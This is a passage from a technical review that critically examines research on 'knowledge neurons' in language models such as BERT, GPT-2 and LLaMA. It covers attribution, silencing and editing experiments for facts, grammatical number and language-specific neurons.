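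The researchers then filtered the neurons in two steps. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. Some of these might respond to grammar or to a certain word in the prompt, so the researchers kept only those that recurred across most wordings of the fact, starting with a threshold of 70%. For each relation, they then raised or lowered this threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average fact had between two and five neurons.

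The method found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. This number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the filter until it was, so it is not evidence that BERT uses only about four neurons for a fact. The 0.2 threshold is relative, so the highest-scoring neuron for a prompt always passes it, even if its effect is tiny. The score follows the probability of the correct answer, whether or not the model would give that answer, so the method can find "knowledge neurons" for facts that the model gets wrong.

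### The effect of silencing and doubling

For comparison, Dai and colleagues made a second list by the same procedure, but scored each neuron by its activation. They then silenced the neurons on each list, or doubled their activations, and measured the probability of the correct answer.

| | Knowledge neurons | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Silenced | -29.03% | -1.47% |
| Doubled | +31.17% | -1.27% |

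These are average relative changes, and they can leave the answer unchanged. Suppose the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60 and the runner-up, "Cork", 0.10. A 29% cut reduces "Dublin" to 0.43. Even if all the lost probability went to "Cork", it would rise only to 0.27, and the model would still answer "Dublin". The researchers did not report how often silencing changed the model's answer. By the necessity test, these neurons contribute to recalling the fact, but the model can often recall it without them.

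The comparison also favours the knowledge neurons because they were chosen by scores that estimate how much the probability depends on them, while the neurons in the other list only had to be active. The silencing test therefore largely checks that neurons chosen for having an effect do have one. A stricter test would use some wordings to find the neurons and others to measure the effect, but the paper mentions no such split.

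There is better evidence that the lists differ from fact to fact. Two facts with different relations shared an average of 0.09 neurons, compared with 1.92 for the lists based on activation. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23, about 30% of a typical list, so some of these neurons may represent "capital of", or city names in general, rather than Dublin's relationship to Ireland.

Dai and colleagues also collected new texts with the Bing search engine and hid a word in each. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject, with a random word hidden. This shows that the neurons respond to text outside the original prompts. But because the hidden word was the answer only in the first group, a neuron that helps predict "Dublin" for any reason would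 show the same pattern.

A few examples address this problem. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" but 1.27 on a sentence that called Dublin an iconic destination, even though "Dublin" was the hidden word in both. But the paper gives such examples for only three facts and takes them from the extremes of the ranking.

To test specificity, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, measured how much an intervention affected the intended fact and a random fact of another type. They divided the average change for the intended fact by the average change for the random one, once for silencing and once for amplification, and added the two ratios. For Dai and colleagues' method, with English prompts and a multilingual version of BERT, the sum was 3.9. This means that, on average,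 changing a fact's neurons affected that fact only about twice as much as an unrelated one.

Chen and colleagues started the integral from the neuron's activation on a partly masked prompt instead of from zero. This raised the sum only slightly for English prompts, to 4.0, but raised it from 5.6 to 10.3 for Chinese prompts.

### Updating a fact and erasing a relation

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts permanently. To replace an old answer with a new one, they edited the output vector vᵢ of each knowledge neuron:

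new vᵢ = vᵢ − t + 8t′

Here t is the model's vector for the old answer and t′ is its vector for the new one. To limit damage to similar facts, the researchers left out neurons listed for at least 10% of the facts with the same relation. They tested ten facts per relation, replacing each answer with a random one of the same type, such as another city.

The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. The old answer stopped being the top prediction in 48.5%, so in about 14% of cases the model switched to a third answer. The same edit to randomly chosen neurons changed the answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the new one.

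The effect of editing about four neurons is real, but it does not show that those neurons held the old fact. An edited neuron pushes the model towards the new word whenever the neuron is active, so the edit could work on any neuron that is strongly active on the prompt, whatever it did before. Many random neurons are nearly inactive on a given prompt, so changing their output vectors has little effect. Neurons with high activations but low attribution scores would have been a better comparison.

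To erase a whole relation, the researchers set to zero the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often in the lists for its facts. They measured the effect using perplexity.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
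| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The last column is the paper's best evidence of specificity, because perplexity always rose far more on the erased relation than on the others. But "erased" is too strong a word. The intact model's perplexity on birthplaces was already 1,450, so it had little knowledge of them to remove. It had much more knowledge of citizenship, and its perplexity there was only 38.3 after the erasure, so the edit weakened this knowledge but left most of it in place.

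### Different wordings, different neurons

The filter across wordings assumes that a fact has the same neurons however someone asks about it. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by searching for neurons separately for each wording. It used 27,610 facts and three models that write text from left to right: GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B.

They gave each fact a consistency score, which is the number of neurons found for at least two wordings divided by the number found for any wording. For example, suppose that three wordings lead to these lists:

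- wording 1: neurons 1, 2 and 3
- wording 2: neurons 1, 4 and 5
- wording 3: neurons 2, 6 and 7

Seven different neurons appear in the lists, and two of them (1 and 2) appear twice, so the score is 2/7, or 0.29. If a neuron had to appear in all three lists to count, the score would be zero.

The researchers called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. They ran the analysis with three versions of the attribution method, and the share of facts that were inconsistent under all three was 42% in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B. They chose the 0.1 cut-off themselves, but it is lenient, since a fact passes if just one in ten of its neurons appears twice. With a cut-off calculated from the distribution of the scores, the share for LLaMA3-8B was 70%. The facts that passed the 0.1 cut-off in that model had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19.

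The paper also reports a highly significant difference between the scores of consistent and inconsistent facts. This result adds no evidence, because the researchers formed the two groups by splitting the scores at a threshold.

Noise could explain part of the inconsistency. If a neuron scores just above the attribution threshold for one wording and just below it for another, it will drop off one of the lists even though its role has hardly changed. But in that case, erasing the neurons found for one wording should still damage the answers to the others. Chen and colleagues therefore erased neurons by setting their weights to zero, and used three measures that are common in research on editing models:

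- *Reliability* measures whether the edit works on the prompt the researcher edited.
- *Generality* measures whether it also works on other wordings.
- *Locality* measures whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same.

An erasure works if the model no longer gives the right answer, so a reliability of 0.34 means that the erasure worked on 34% of the edited prompts. The table shows the results for LLaMA3-8B.

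| Facts | Neurons erased | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One wording's | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Consistent | All wordings' | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | One wording's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | All wordings' | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons identified for one wording made the model fail on only 4% of the other wordings. Noise near the threshold can't easily explain such a low figure. For most facts in this model, a neuron that matters for one wording seems to matter little for the others.

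Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised generality to 0.40, meaning the model failed on 40% of rewordings, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text and changed its answers to 50% of the unrelated prompts. Because unrelated answers changed more often than rewordings failed, the higher generality may reflect damage to the model as a whole. The erased set was also much larger, and the researchers did not compare it with a random set of the same size.

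Reliability is low. The model still gave the right answer about two-thirds of the time after these neurons were silenced, on the same prompt used to find them. Most facts in this model therefore fail the necessity test even on the original wording.

### Do the neurons belong to the question?

Chen and colleagues proposed an alternative called query localisation. In this account, the neurons for an inconsistent fact are tied to a particular query, or way of asking about the fact, and attention selects which of these neurons become active. For example, two questions with the answer "Beijing" may each have their own neurons, and the neurons for one stay inactive while the model answers the other.

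They tested the first part by silencing and amplifying different sets of neurons while the model answered one wording of a query. The neurons found for that wording had a large effect on the answer. For inconsistent facts, the neurons found for other wordings had a much smaller effect.

For the second part, they looked for tokens that received unusually high total attention from a given attention head, and reduced those attention scores. The neurons found for that wording became less active, and the probability of the answer fell. The activations of neurons found for other wordings, and of random neurons, hardly changed.

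This result is consistent with attention selecting neurons, but other explanations would also make it likely. Weakening attention deprives the active neurons of information about the subject, while neurons that already had low activation have little to lose. The researchers compared the effect on different groups of neurons but did not report the effect of weakening other, randomly chosen attention scores.

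As further support, they offered a better way to choose neurons for editing. They took each neuron's scores for all wordings of a fact and calculated

0.7 × (average score) − 0.3 × (standard deviation)

They then edited the neurons with the highest results. When they erased inconsistent facts from LLaMA3-8B, generality was 0.30, compared with 0.04 when they edited the neurons for one wording. Locality was 0.88, and perplexity rose by only 9%. The average of reliability, generality and locality was 0.51, compared with 0.43 for the neurons for one wording and 0.42 for the neurons for all wordings.

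The gain is useful, but it is strange evidence for query localisation. The formula favours neurons that score highly and evenly across wordings, much as Dai and colleagues' filter did. If these facts really used separate neurons for each query, there should be few such neurons. The improvement suggests that even "inconsistent" facts share some neurons across wordings, and that searching one wording at a time tends to miss them.

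Reliability stayed at 0.34, so the new selection did not make the erasure work more often on the edited prompt. The method also does not solve the problem of side effects. After edits to 100 facts, one after another, generality was much higher than with neurons selected using one wording (0.41 against 0.08), but locality was lower (0.39 against 0.48).

Members of the same group had earlier studied translation, which changes the wording even more. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen and colleagues searched for neurons with English and Chinese prompts and kept those that appeared in both lists. They called these "language-independent knowledge neurons" and found most of them in the last one or two layers. On Chinese prompts, editing them scored 7.2 on the measure that compares related with unrelated facts, against 2.3 for neurons found only through English prompts. On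 English prompts, the advantage was much smaller (2.4 against 2.1), and editing each language's neurons in turn scored higher than both (3.8).

### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Silencing a fact's neurons might also leave the answer intact because the model has a spare set of neurons for that fact. The same paper introduced the term "degenerate knowledge neurons" for this case. "Degenerate" comes from biology, where it describes a system in which different structures can do the same job.

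Suppose a search finds ten neurons for a fact. Silencing only neurons 1 and 2, or only neurons 3, 4 and 5, has little effect, but silencing all five makes the answer much less likely. Chen and colleagues would conclude that each group stores the fact and that the model needs at least one of them. Each group may also serve other facts, so neither is simply redundant.

They required that silencing any part of the combined set lower the probability of the answer by no more than a threshold T_low, and that silencing the whole set lower it by more than T_high. Since n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets, they searched only pairs. They silenced each neuron alone, kept those whose silencing lowered the probability only slightly, and then silenced these two at a time.

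A pair can pass without being a case of backup if T_high is less than twice T_low. For example, if T_low is 5 percentage points and T_high is 8, two neurons that each contribute 4.5 points independently would pass, even though neither compensates for the other.

The researchers also used these neurons to check facts. They gave the model true and false statements and classified a statement as true if the neurons' average activation exceeded a threshold. With a multilingual GPT model and English statements, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.021 to 0.433. The paper describes this as a 1,962% improvement, but the original score was almost zero, and only 31% of the statements the method accepted were true.

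Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, grouped a fact's neurons into sets of any size, rather than only pairs, based on the strength of the connections between them. They kept the sets that could produce the answer with high probability. In GPT-2, silencing some of a fact's sets lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 9.32%, while silencing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. Most of the loss came when they silenced the last set, as one would expect if each set can replace the others.

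In the same experiment, the researchers also applied the older search to GPT-2. Silencing both neurons of a pair it found lowered the probability by only 0.9% on average. Results from the later method support the idea of degeneracy, but most of the pairs first used as evidence for it seem to have been unimportant, at least in this model.

Degeneracy and query localisation make different predictions. If each wording simply had its own neurons, erasing them should make the model fail on that wording. LLaMA3-8B usually didn't fail, which fits better with backup neurons. But both ideas could be true, since a model could have several sets of neurons for each wording.

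Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found similar redundancy among whole layers. They studied LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For each prompt, they looked for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name for the model to give the right answer, in this case "German".

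To test whether the answer depended on a layer, they let the running state at the name's position skip that layer. In the skipped layer, they inserted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", the information about Merkel had not depended on that layer. They started at the model's input, skipped as many layers as possible, and continued from the next layer they could not skip.

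For most facts, the minimal set contained several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set, which was longer and extended deeper into the model. The researchers believe that the model normally uses the shorter sets and that the alternatives are backups.

Each layer contains attention heads and thousands of neurons, so these results don't show which neurons are involved. But they suggest that a few neurons in one layer are unlikely to be the only place where a model can retrieve a fact. Hochman and colleagues also suggest that an edit may work by interrupting a step needed to retrieve the fact, even if the model stores the fact elsewhere.

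### Neurons for objects in images

Researchers have also looked for knowledge neurons in models that accept images as well as text. Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, studied MiniGPT-4, which converts an image into a series of tokens and passes them to a language model. The knowledge they looked for was the ability to name an object, such as a bear, in a caption.

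With images, a researcher can remove an object and leave almost everything else unchanged. Sato and Takagi painted a bear out of a photograph and kept the neurons whose activations differed most between the two versions. They then multiplied each neuron's activation by the slope of the model's score for the word "bear" and kept the neurons where the product was high. This resembles Dai and colleagues' attribution score, but uses one slope instead of 20.

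They tested 30 objects with three images each. For each object, they added random noise to the selected neurons and checked whether the model's caption still named the object. They did the same with images of other objects. They also compared their method with two earlier ones, by Schwettmann and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues.

| Search method | Target object missing from caption | Other objects still named |
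|---|---|---|
| Sato and Takagi | 77% | 70% |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | 75% | 37% |
| Pan and colleagues | 37% | 74% |

The new method had the best balance, although the paper's text wrongly says it came first on both measures. In one caption, the bear became "a large, dark-haired man standing on a rocky outcropping", so the model could still describe the rest of the scene. With Schwettmann and colleagues' neurons, the caption for the same image was a long string of the letter R.

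But even with the best method, about 30% of captions for other images failed to name their object. The noise was also very large, with a typical size of 40 to 120. In the paper's examples, an activation change of 0.8 to 2.5 was enough for a neuron to pass the first filter. Noise this strong pushes a model far outside its normal states, which is also a weakness of zero ablation.

The three methods also located the neurons in different parts of the same model. Sato and Takagi found them mainly in the middle and later layers, Schwettmann and colleagues' method found them mainly in earlier layers, and Pan and colleagues' method mainly in the last layer. The researchers used a single model and set the thresholds by hand for each object, so it is unclear how well their result would hold elsewhere.

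### A test in which silencing strengthened the answer

Researchers still use Dai and colleagues' method, and not only to study facts. Some have used it to find neurons for grammatical number, and *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies it to knowledge about social bias. So it matters whether a high attribution score really means that a neuron stores something.

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argues that individual neurons do not store facts, at least in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Balogh scored that layer's 3,072 neurons on 20 factual prompts and silenced the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. This raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points, when it should have lowered it if these neurons stored the facts. The probability rose for 17 prompts, fell for one and hardly changed for two.

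The lists also overlapped heavily, even though the prompts concerned different facts. Eight neurons each appeared in the lists for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Balogh had already identified these eight as part of a group of 27 that help control how strongly the layer adjusts the model's prediction. Many neurons in the group push the model towards common words such as "the". According to Balogh, attention has already brought the factual answer into the running state by this point, and silencing the neurons lets that answer reach the output. In this view, integrated gradients identify neurons that influence an answer, and Dai and colleagues wrongly concluded that those neurons store the fact.

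The rise in probability is surprising because a positive attribution score is supposed to mark a neuron that supports the answer. The neurons may act differently when a researcher silences 20 of them together, or the ranking may have included neurons that strongly lower the answer's probability as well as those that strongly raise it.

Balogh also copied the 20 neurons' activations from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's. The first country's capital never became the answer in five attempts, and its probability changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. The neurons therefore failed the sufficiency test for carrying the fact, though five attempts are very few.

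These experiments cover one small model, and those using prompts tested only its last layer. MLP blocks in earlier layers could still store facts, and Balogh accepts previous evidence that blocks in the middle layers promote correct answers. The heavy overlap also contrasts with Dai and colleagues' finding that facts with different relations shared almost no neurons in BERT. Unlike GPT-2, BERT reads the text on both sides of a blank, and Balogh leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts.

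## Neurons for grammar and for particular languages: minimal pairs and masking

Claims about neurons are harder to test with facts than with grammar. If silencing a few neurons makes "Ottawa" less likely as the capital of Canada, any other city could take its place, and it is unclear which other answers should also change. Grammatical rules apply to thousands of words, so a researcher can predict what a neuron for plural nouns should and should not affect.

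### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two phrases that differ in one feature, which makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "this student" and "*this students" (the asterisk marks the ungrammatical phrase). There is only one wrong alternative, so a researcher can compare just two probabilities. The rule that "this" or "these" must agree with its noun covers every countable noun, so it is easy to generate many test sentences. Researchers can then use other words to test whether a neuron is specific to plural. Silencing a plural neuron should make "several" and "two" less likely as well as "these", but should hardly affect "the", which goes with both singular and plural nouns.

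Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, used this approach to study how language models make verbs agree with their subjects. They gave GPT-2 the beginning of a sentence, such as "The athlete", and divided the probability of the wrong verb form ("confuse") by that of the right one ("confuses"). They then used activation patching, recording one neuron's activation on "The athletes", which differs only in grammatical number, and inserting it into the run on "The athlete". They measured the neuron's contribution to agreement by how much this raised the ratio.

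When the verb came directly after the subject, the strongest neurons had larger effects in later layers. When even one adverb came between them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero by the final layer. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement. They also found that the most important neurons overlapped more between sentence structures that linguists would consider similar.

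The study kept the top 5% of neurons in each layer, about 38 per layer in GPT-2 Small, rather than isolating a single neuron for grammatical number. It counted 768 neurons per layer, which is the width of the model's running state. The MLP block's hidden layer is four times as wide, so these are probably not MLP neurons, and the argument that individual coordinates should have meanings may not apply to them.

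### A singular neuron and a plural neuron

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, narrowed the search to single MLP neurons. They applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method for finding knowledge neurons to grammar, mainly in BERT. Their test sentences came from BLiMP, a public collection of minimal pairs, and included 1,000 pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". Because BERT reads the text on both sides of a blank, they could hide the word before the noun and score each neuron's effect on the probability of the correct word.

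The pairs contained 283 different combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those". The researchers inserted each combination into all 1,000 sentences and looked for neurons that scored highly in most of the sentences. They were treating a combination such as "those horses" as a fact and the sentences as different wordings of it. The table shows how often four of the neurons appeared in the results.

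| Neuron | "this" | "that" | "these" | "those" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural neuron (layer 10 of 12) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Singular neuron (layer 11) | 88% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| A neuron the researchers set aside (layer 12) | 92% | 90% | 3% | 0% |
| Another neuron in layer 12 | 0% | 85% | 0% | 4% |

The evidence for the plural neuron is clear, since it appeared for every combination with a plural word and for none with a singular word. The evidence for a single neuron for singular number is weaker. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for it, 93% and 75%. A neuron in the last layer appeared more often, but Niu and colleagues set it aside because it had a strong effect in the few "these" combinations where it appeared. The last neuron in the table seems to be connected with the word "that" rather than with singular number in general.

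The researchers then silenced the plural neuron and measured the probabilities of 24 words that can come before a noun. All the plural words became less likely, including "two", "several" and "various", while most singular words became more likely. Words that go with both kinds of noun changed little. The search for the neuron had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those", so its design did not guarantee the results for the other words. Those results are therefore better evidence than most silencing tests on facts, which measure the effect on the same answer used to find the neurons.

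The one exception was "scattered", which also became significantly less likely even though it can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". English speakers use it more often with plural nouns. Some other words with a similar bias, such as "all", showed smaller changes. Silencing the singular neuron had a weaker and roughly opposite effect on most words, but "single", "unique" and "sole" did not fit this pattern.

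Silencing also rarely changed which word BERT preferred. Before silencing, BERT gave the grammatical word the higher probability in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the version of the test. Silencing lowered this figure by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points.

The small number of neurons partly reflects which word was hidden. When the researchers hid the noun instead and asked BERT to complete "this ___", they found dozens of neurons each for singular and plural. This is probably because the attribution method scores neurons on the probability of one particular word. With only four possible answers, neurons for grammatical number can recur across all of them, but with hundreds of nouns, the lists probably also include neurons that favour particular nouns.

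Niu and colleagues also compared these results with those for facts. In BERT, neurons of both kinds were mostly in the last layers, and the search narrowed both down about equally well. They measured how similar the pattern of attribution scores was from prompt to prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.56 for the determiner test and between 0.21 and 0.87 for the various factual relations. They suggested that one mechanism may handle both grammar and facts.

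The comparison is less convincing in GPT-2, where the similarity for determiner-noun agreement was between 0.15 and 0.24, lower than for any of the factual relations (0.27 or more). The same method also tends to find neurons in the last layers, close to the output, so a shared location may reflect the search method more than the model.

### Does a weak effect mean that nothing is stored?

Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in how words appear together, rather than knowledge. They based this partly on the grammar experiments, in which silencing the neurons seldom changed the model's choice and the plural neuron affected words like "scattered" that follow usage rather than a grammatical rule. They also cited edited facts, which often failed to carry over to reversed statements or synonyms.

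The first reason does not support the conclusion because, as with facts, silencing neurons can greatly change a word's probability without changing the model's choice if the right word starts far enough ahead.

A language model can strongly prefer the correct form of a verb to the wrong one. In GPT-2, Finlayson and colleagues found that switching the subject between singular and plural changed the ratio of the two verb forms' probabilities by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 5,000 when the verb came directly after the subject. This factor combines the model's preferences in both sentences, so if they are equally strong, the right form is about 30 to 70 times as likely as the wrong one in each. Masking one neuron would change the model's choice only if that neuron accounted for nearly all of that difference.

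Backup neurons could also explain a weak effect, as they could for facts. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) reported a related problem in models like BERT that fill in blanks, where tests of behaviour understate how sensitive the neurons are to agreement. So the low rate of changed choices shows that the plural neuron is seldom necessary, but not what it represents.

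The evidence from "scattered" is more interesting, but it also has another explanation. BERT is trained to predict hidden words, and knowing that the next noun is plural helps predict "scattered" as well as "these". A neuron that represented the noun's number perfectly would therefore still affect "scattered" if later computation used it for prediction. The result shows that the neuron's output does more than enforce a grammatical rule, but the neuron may still carry information about number.

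A sufficiency test would help settle this. A researcher could copy the plural neuron's activation from "___ horses" into "___ horse" and check whether BERT then assigns a higher probability to "these" and a lower one to "every". If so, it would be reasonable to call the neuron a variable for number, even if other neurons held the same value.

Either way, silencing this neuron is a poor method for making BERT produce ungrammatical phrases, and it changes the probabilities of words unrelated to the rule. The effects may be even smaller in larger models. Silencing neurons for subject-verb agreement changed the probabilities less in LLaMA-2 than in GPT-2, which the researchers attributed to each neuron being relatively less important in a larger model.

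### Selecting neurons by language

The 2022 study of agreement in several languages also found that left-to-right models use the same agreement neurons across languages. Other researchers have looked for neurons that a model uses for only one language. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most common method, which measures how evenly a neuron's activity spreads across languages.

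They ran each model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and recorded the share of tokens on which each neuron had an activation above zero. For each neuron, they divided these shares by their sum, so that they added up to 1, and calculated the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where pₖ is the resulting share for language k. The entropy is low if nearly all of a neuron's activity is in one language and high if the activity is equal in all of them. The table shows four invented neurons and three languages.

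| Neuron | Active on Chinese | Active on Japanese | Active on French | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 3% | 3% | 0.37 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 3% | 0.79 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
| D | 0.6% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.37 |

Neuron D has the same entropy as neuron A even though it is almost never active. To exclude such neurons, the researchers required a minimum level of activity in at least one language. In LLaMA-2 70B, a neuron had to be active on more than 51.5% of that language's tokens. They then selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, about 23,000 in this model.

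"Language-specific" is therefore a relative label. Neuron B could qualify if most other neurons were more like C. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method counts a neuron shared by several languages as specific to each of them. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to programming languages, warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds. The choice of languages matters too. If French were the only Romance language in the set, a neuron for Romance languages would look like a French neuron.

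In LLaMA-2 70B, the method found only 836 neurons for English but about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of six other languages. Tang and colleagues suggested that English needs fewer neurons because it dominates the training data. Alternatively, many neurons important for English may also be active on other languages, which would raise their entropy and lead the method to exclude them.

### Silencing a language

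The researchers silenced each language's neurons, which many papers call masking, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose mostly in the language whose neurons they silenced, and somewhat in related languages. Chinese and Japanese, for example, shared about 25% of their neurons, possibly because they share many characters.

They also asked LLaMA-2 70B open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. The original ratings were low, between 2.9 and 4.3. The table shows how many points they fell.

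| Neurons silenced | Fall in that language | Largest fall in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 (French) |
| French | 1.69 | 1.22 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 1.50 | 1.62 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 0.96 | 1.02 (Spanish) |
| Indonesian | 1.32 | 1.09 (French) |
| Japanese | 1.02 | 1.09 (Chinese) |

Silencing random neurons changed no rating by more than 0.26 points, so the language neurons clearly matter. But in three of the six cases, silencing them lowered another language's rating slightly more than that of the intended language. French and Spanish are closely related, which could explain why they affect each other, but neither is related to Vietnamese. The neurons therefore showed good specificity when the researchers measured perplexity, but much less when they measured answer quality.

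In one example from the study, the researchers asked the model in Simplified Chinese to imagine standing on the summit of Mount Everest. With the neurons for Simplified Chinese silenced, it answered in Traditional Chinese characters, inserted an English sentence, and spelled part of the mountain's name with Latin letters. The answer was still about a proud climber on the summit, so the model had evidently understood the question but could no longer keep to the right script.

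Script may be a large part of what such neurons represent. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies the entropy method to neurons and sparse autoencoder features, and its title states a conclusion of this kind.

### Choosing a language and being good at it

Tang and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, raising the activations of a language's neurons to their average level on text in that language. They did this because LLaMA-2 often replied in English to questions in other languages. They measured separately whether the answer was in the right language and how good it was.

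On average across the six languages, the share of answers in the right language rose from 70% to 96%, and for Indonesian it rose from 40% to 99%. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) found a similar degree of control in other experiments, where changing fewer than 1% of a model's neurons drastically altered the probability of the target language appearing.

The quality of the answers hardly changed. The average rating rose from 3.79 to 3.95, and the rating for Vietnamese fell slightly. The average gain of 0.16 points, which the paper calls remarkable, is smaller than some of the changes caused by silencing random neurons. Even the Indonesian answers, most of which had been in the wrong language, improved by only 0.12 points.

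In another example, the researchers asked a question in Spanish about managing time, silenced the Spanish neurons and activated the Chinese ones. The model gave relevant advice in Chinese, apart from the first word, "Time". If the Spanish neurons were necessary for understanding Spanish, the model should have failed to understand the question. This is only one example, but it suggests that these neurons affect the language of the answer more than they affect comprehension.

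Controlling which language a model uses is therefore different from making the model competent in it. Mondal and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons could improve a model's performance in languages with little training data. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) reports that Mondal and colleagues found fine-tuning only the language-specific neurons was not enough to improve performance on other tasks. We would expect this if the neurons mainly select a language. A model that answers a question badly in English will probably answer it badly in Indonesian too, even if an intervention makes it use Indonesian every time.

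### Selecting neurons by their contribution

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argued that the entropy method finds neurons that respond to a language, which may not be the neurons the model needs for that language. They proposed defining a language's neurons by the effect of silencing them. Silencing neurons specific to Vietnamese, for example, should lower performance in Vietnamese more than in other languages.

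Silencing every possible set of neurons would take far too long, so CRANE first estimates each neuron's contribution. It starts with the model's output score and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to their estimated contributions. It then repeats this layer by layer towards the input, keeping the total the same. This gives every neuron a relevance score for each text.

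For each neuron and language, the method then calculates the kurtosis of these scores, which is

average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

where R is the relevance on one text, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high if a neuron has about the same relevance on most texts and an extreme value on a few. CRANE selects neurons whose kurtosis is high for the target language and low for the others. This is a strange choice for finding necessary neurons, because a neuron that contributed moderately to every Vietnamese text would have low kurtosis, and the method would miss it.

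Le and Li evaluated the selected neurons in LLaMA2-7B on multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. The first row of the table gives the original accuracy, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. Each random set had the same number of neurons as the CRANE set for that language.

| Neurons silenced | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
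| CRANE, English | -11.0 | -6.7 | -9.1 |
| CRANE, Chinese | -2.1 | -1.6 | -3.8 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | -10.6 | -6.5 | -14.9 |
| Random, for English | -3.3 | -2.9 | -0.4 |
| Random, for Chinese | -2.0 | -3.1 | -1.2 |
| Random, for Vietnamese | -0.9 | -2.0 | -1.2 |

The Vietnamese neurons support the paper's conclusion that neurons can be selective for a language without being exclusive to it. Silencing them reduced Vietnamese accuracy to 22.3%, slightly worse than guessing among four options, but also lowered English accuracy by 10.6 points. The English neurons are a borderline case, because silencing them lowered English accuracy by the most points, but Vietnamese accuracy started lower and fell by about the same fraction (24%).

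The Chinese neurons do not meet the paper's definition, because silencing them hurt performance in English and Vietnamese more than in Chinese. Silencing random neurons lowered the Chinese score about twice as much as silencing the Chinese neurons did.

The researchers summarised selectivity in a single score, which combines two ratios:

- the loss in the target language divided by the sum of that loss and the largest loss in another language
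- the loss in the target language divided by its original score

For the Vietnamese neurons, the first ratio is 14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6), or 0.58, and the second is 14.9 / 37.2, or 0.40. The final score is their harmonic mean, 0.47. The first ratio would be 1 for a set that affected only its own language and 0.5 for one that damaged two languages equally. The final score was 0.33 for the English neurons and 0.08 for the Chinese ones. The random set for Chinese scored higher, at 0.15, although the paper claims that CRANE beat random selection in every setting.

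In the same experiment, no set chosen by the entropy method lowered any test score by more than 1.2 points, so these neurons mattered less than many random ones. This makes sense if they mainly control which language the model writes, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter and does not require writing in any particular language. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these neurons are the key to a model's ability in a language.

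On open-ended questions, the Chinese neurons now looked selective. Masking them lowered the rating by 0.90 points in Chinese, 0.66 in English and 0.34 in Vietnamese. But masking the Vietnamese neurons lowered the English rating by 1.10 points and the Vietnamese rating by only 0.21. The ratings were also very noisy. Masking one random set of neurons lowered the Chinese rating by 0.94 points, more than masking CRANE's Chinese neurons did.

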